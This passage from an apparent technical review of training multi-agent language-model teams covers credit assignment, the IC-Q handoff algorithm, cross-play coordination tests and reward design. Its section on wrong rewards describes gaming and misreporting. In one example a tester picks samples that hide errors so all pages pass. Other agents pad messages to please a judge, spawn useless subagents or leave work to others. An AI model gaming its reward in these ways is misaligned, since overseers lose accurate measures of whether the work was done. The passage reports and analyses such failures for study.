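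C3 is the only method among the survey's 84 works that explicitly estimates the value of individual messages by sampling substitutes for them. SHARP uses sampling to estimate Shapley credit for agents. Both methods need many additional calculations. The survey also warns that combining methods can reward the same contribution twice, for example by crediting both a message and the decision to delegate the work that produced it.

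The survey also argues that a shared reward becomes less informative as runs get longer. In the booking example, the company needs about 30 runs with the field and 30 without to distinguish success rates of 1.00 and 0.88 by two standard errors. If unrelated problems spoil half of all runs, the rates become 0.50 and 0.44, and the company needs about 550 of each. If the planner has written the field in every run so far, the records alone can't show how much the field helps. The survey raises the same difficulty for a decision to start a subagent, since there is no run without the subagent for comparison.

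### Learning whom to hand to

The methods so far assume that someone can collect every agent's records for training. IC-Q, the algorithm in *Learning to Hand Off*, is for agents whose owners don't share them. It uses the paper's handoff model, in which each agent picks its successor. Each agent *i* keeps an estimate, Qᵢ(*o*, *c′*), of the future reward if it hands over to agent *c′* after observing *o*. At each handoff:

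1. The successor looks at what it has received and calculates the value, *b*, of its own best next choice.
2. The previous agent receives *b*, the duration τ of its own turn and the reward R from that turn.
3. It moves its estimate towards R + γ^τ × *b*.

With γ = 0.99, if the planner takes 10 steps without earning a reward and the coder reports a value of 0.88, the planner's new target is 0.99¹⁰ × 0.88 ≈ 0.80. The agents exchange no prompts, notes or model parameters. The algorithm passes three numbers per handoff, although the paper's abstract counts only one.

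The paper tests IC-Q in four settings:

- In an artificial workflow with 10 agents, the error fell with more training data and rose as the agents saw less of the artifact, as the theory predicts.
- Four agents built on GPT-4o-mini solved multiple-choice mathematics questions. IC-Q learned the best of four hand-designed workflows on each of three datasets, with accuracies of 83.6%, 88.1% and 96.0%. On the easiest dataset, it learned to leave out the checker, which was introducing errors.
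- In networks of 100 routers, every message reached its destination.
- Six agents played the parts of a computer processor and had to produce a given memory state. They reached about 80% accuracy on new targets, even after training on only 20% of the range of numbers.

The paper states that IC-Q matches a centralised oracle, but its results table for the mathematics questions compares IC-Q only with hand-designed workflows. The choice of workflow also mattered little on these questions. On the hardest dataset, the best workflow scored 83.6% and simple step-by-step reasoning scored 83.3%.

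The convergence proof covers agents that learn only which agent to hand off to, while their work stays fixed. This includes the first three settings but not the processor, where the agents also learned their local actions. The proof assumes that the set of observations is finite, that the agents explore all situations enough, and, like the handoff model, that the artifact contains everything relevant from earlier turns. Even under these assumptions, the learned values can stay wrong by an amount that depends on the interface gap. For the booking company, the proof covers learning when to call the tester, but not teaching the planner to write the field.

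### New partners

Two teams can learn different conventions and both succeed. Suppose one team learns the earlier convention of writing the field only for local time, and another learns to write it only for UTC. Each team gets every page right, but if they exchange coders, their average success falls to 0.80.

Self-play tests an agent with its original partner, while cross-play tests it with an independently developed one. The MAGRPO and belief-conditioned results above are self-play scores, so they don't show how the agents would do with a new partner. A planner that always writes the field would succeed with any coder that follows it. But if each written field slightly reduces the reward, the planner earns more by writing only the exception, so joint training favours that convention even though it fails with a new partner.

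*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that must coordinate without prior agreement. In the simplest game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob tries to guess which. Alice can switch on a light, which has no penalty, or remove the wall between Bob and the animal, which loses the pair 5 points. She can also end the game for 1 point. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Bob can decline to guess for half a point. If both agents know that "on" means "cat", they earn 10 points. Without such an agreement, Alice should remove the wall for a guaranteed 5 points. If Bob always guesses, the light is better only if he has more than a 75% chance of reading it correctly.

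The prompts explained the cross-play test and told the agents to aim for a high score in it, but most pairs of models still scored well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro always used "on" for "cat" and scored well when paired with a copy of itself, but GPT-5.2 read the same signal as "dog", and each model described its own reading as natural. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed the wall, which was the safe option. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2, so greater capability doesn't reliably solve the problem.

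Telling the agents that their partner was an identical copy made the results worse. The share of cases in which GPT-5.2 removed the wall fell from about 75% to about 5%, and it usually switched on the light whichever animal it saw. A short shared text of general coordination principles, which Hayler and colleagues call a coordination-friendly definition, led the models to choose the safe option consistently.

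The study shows that models from different developers can interpret the same signal differently even before any joint training. It doesn't measure how often training produces incompatible conventions, because its agents worked from prompts and weren't trained together. The company could measure that by training several teams separately and exchanging their coders.

### Scores, failures and the wrong reward

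A higher score after training doesn't necessarily mean that agents coordinate better. In the later coding experiments by Liu and colleagues, the MAGRPO pair had a test pass rate of 71.3%, but its main function called the helper in only 37.9% of programs, so at least a third of the programs must have passed tests without using the other agent's work. A pair trained with a different method used the helper slightly more often (40.2%) but had a lower pass rate (61.0%). Mao and Perrault's cooking team earned a high reward while one of its agents stood idle.

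To see whether training reduces coordination failures, researchers have to count the failures directly. Hayler and colleagues do this for prompted agents by asking each model for its choice 100 times in the same situation, which shows exactly where two conventions clash. Xia and colleagues counted deadlocks in runs with faulty and repaired protocols. Researchers could make similar counts before and after training. The booking company could count missing, wrong and ignored fields separately and check whether each becomes rarer.

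Training can also make failures more common if the team's reward is wrong. If the team receives a reward of 1 when all tests pass, the reward is the same whether or not the planner writes the field. If each written field also subtracted 0.01, training would teach the planner to leave it out, and the share of correct pages would fall from 100% to 88% while the measured reward rose. If the reward also penalised repairs, the tester could earn more by choosing sample bookings that never reveal an error. All pages would then pass, but only 70% would be correct.

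The survey describes several versions of this problem in teams of language models. Agents may write longer messages to please a judge, call tools needlessly or leave the work to others. A main agent rewarded for parallel work may start subagents that do nothing useful. According to the survey, Kimi K2.5 can coordinate up to 100 subagents. Early in training, its developers gave it bonuses for parallel work and for finished subtasks, but they reduced both to zero by the end.

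Designers choose most of these weights. The reward for the phone task in the October paper has 11 terms, including 4.0 for success, 0.08 for a useful message and −0.15 for a premature answer. The researchers sensibly evaluated success separately from this reward, because a team could otherwise improve its score by earning the smaller rewards.

Preference learning doesn't require a scoring formula. An annotator compares two complete runs and picks the better one, and these choices are used either to fit a reward model or to adjust the agents directly. Liu and colleagues tested both methods, but used a fixed scoring formula instead of human annotators to pick the better run. The experiment therefore measures how much performance is lost when training uses only comparisons, and can't show whether human judgements would correct a bad formula. For agents with separate histories, the reward-model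 method scored 86.3 on summaries, compared with 93.5 for MAGRPO using the formula itself. On a test of function calls, it got 22.7% right, compared with 43.8% for MAGRPO. In travel planning, only 41.5% of the direct method's plans met basic constraints, compared with 66.2% for untrained agents working in parallel.

An annotator also needs to see the relevant difference between the two outputs. If an annotator in Auckland compares two booking pages in the evening, when Auckland and Greenwich have the same date, both pages look right, and the planner learns nothing about the customer's time zone from the annotator's choice.
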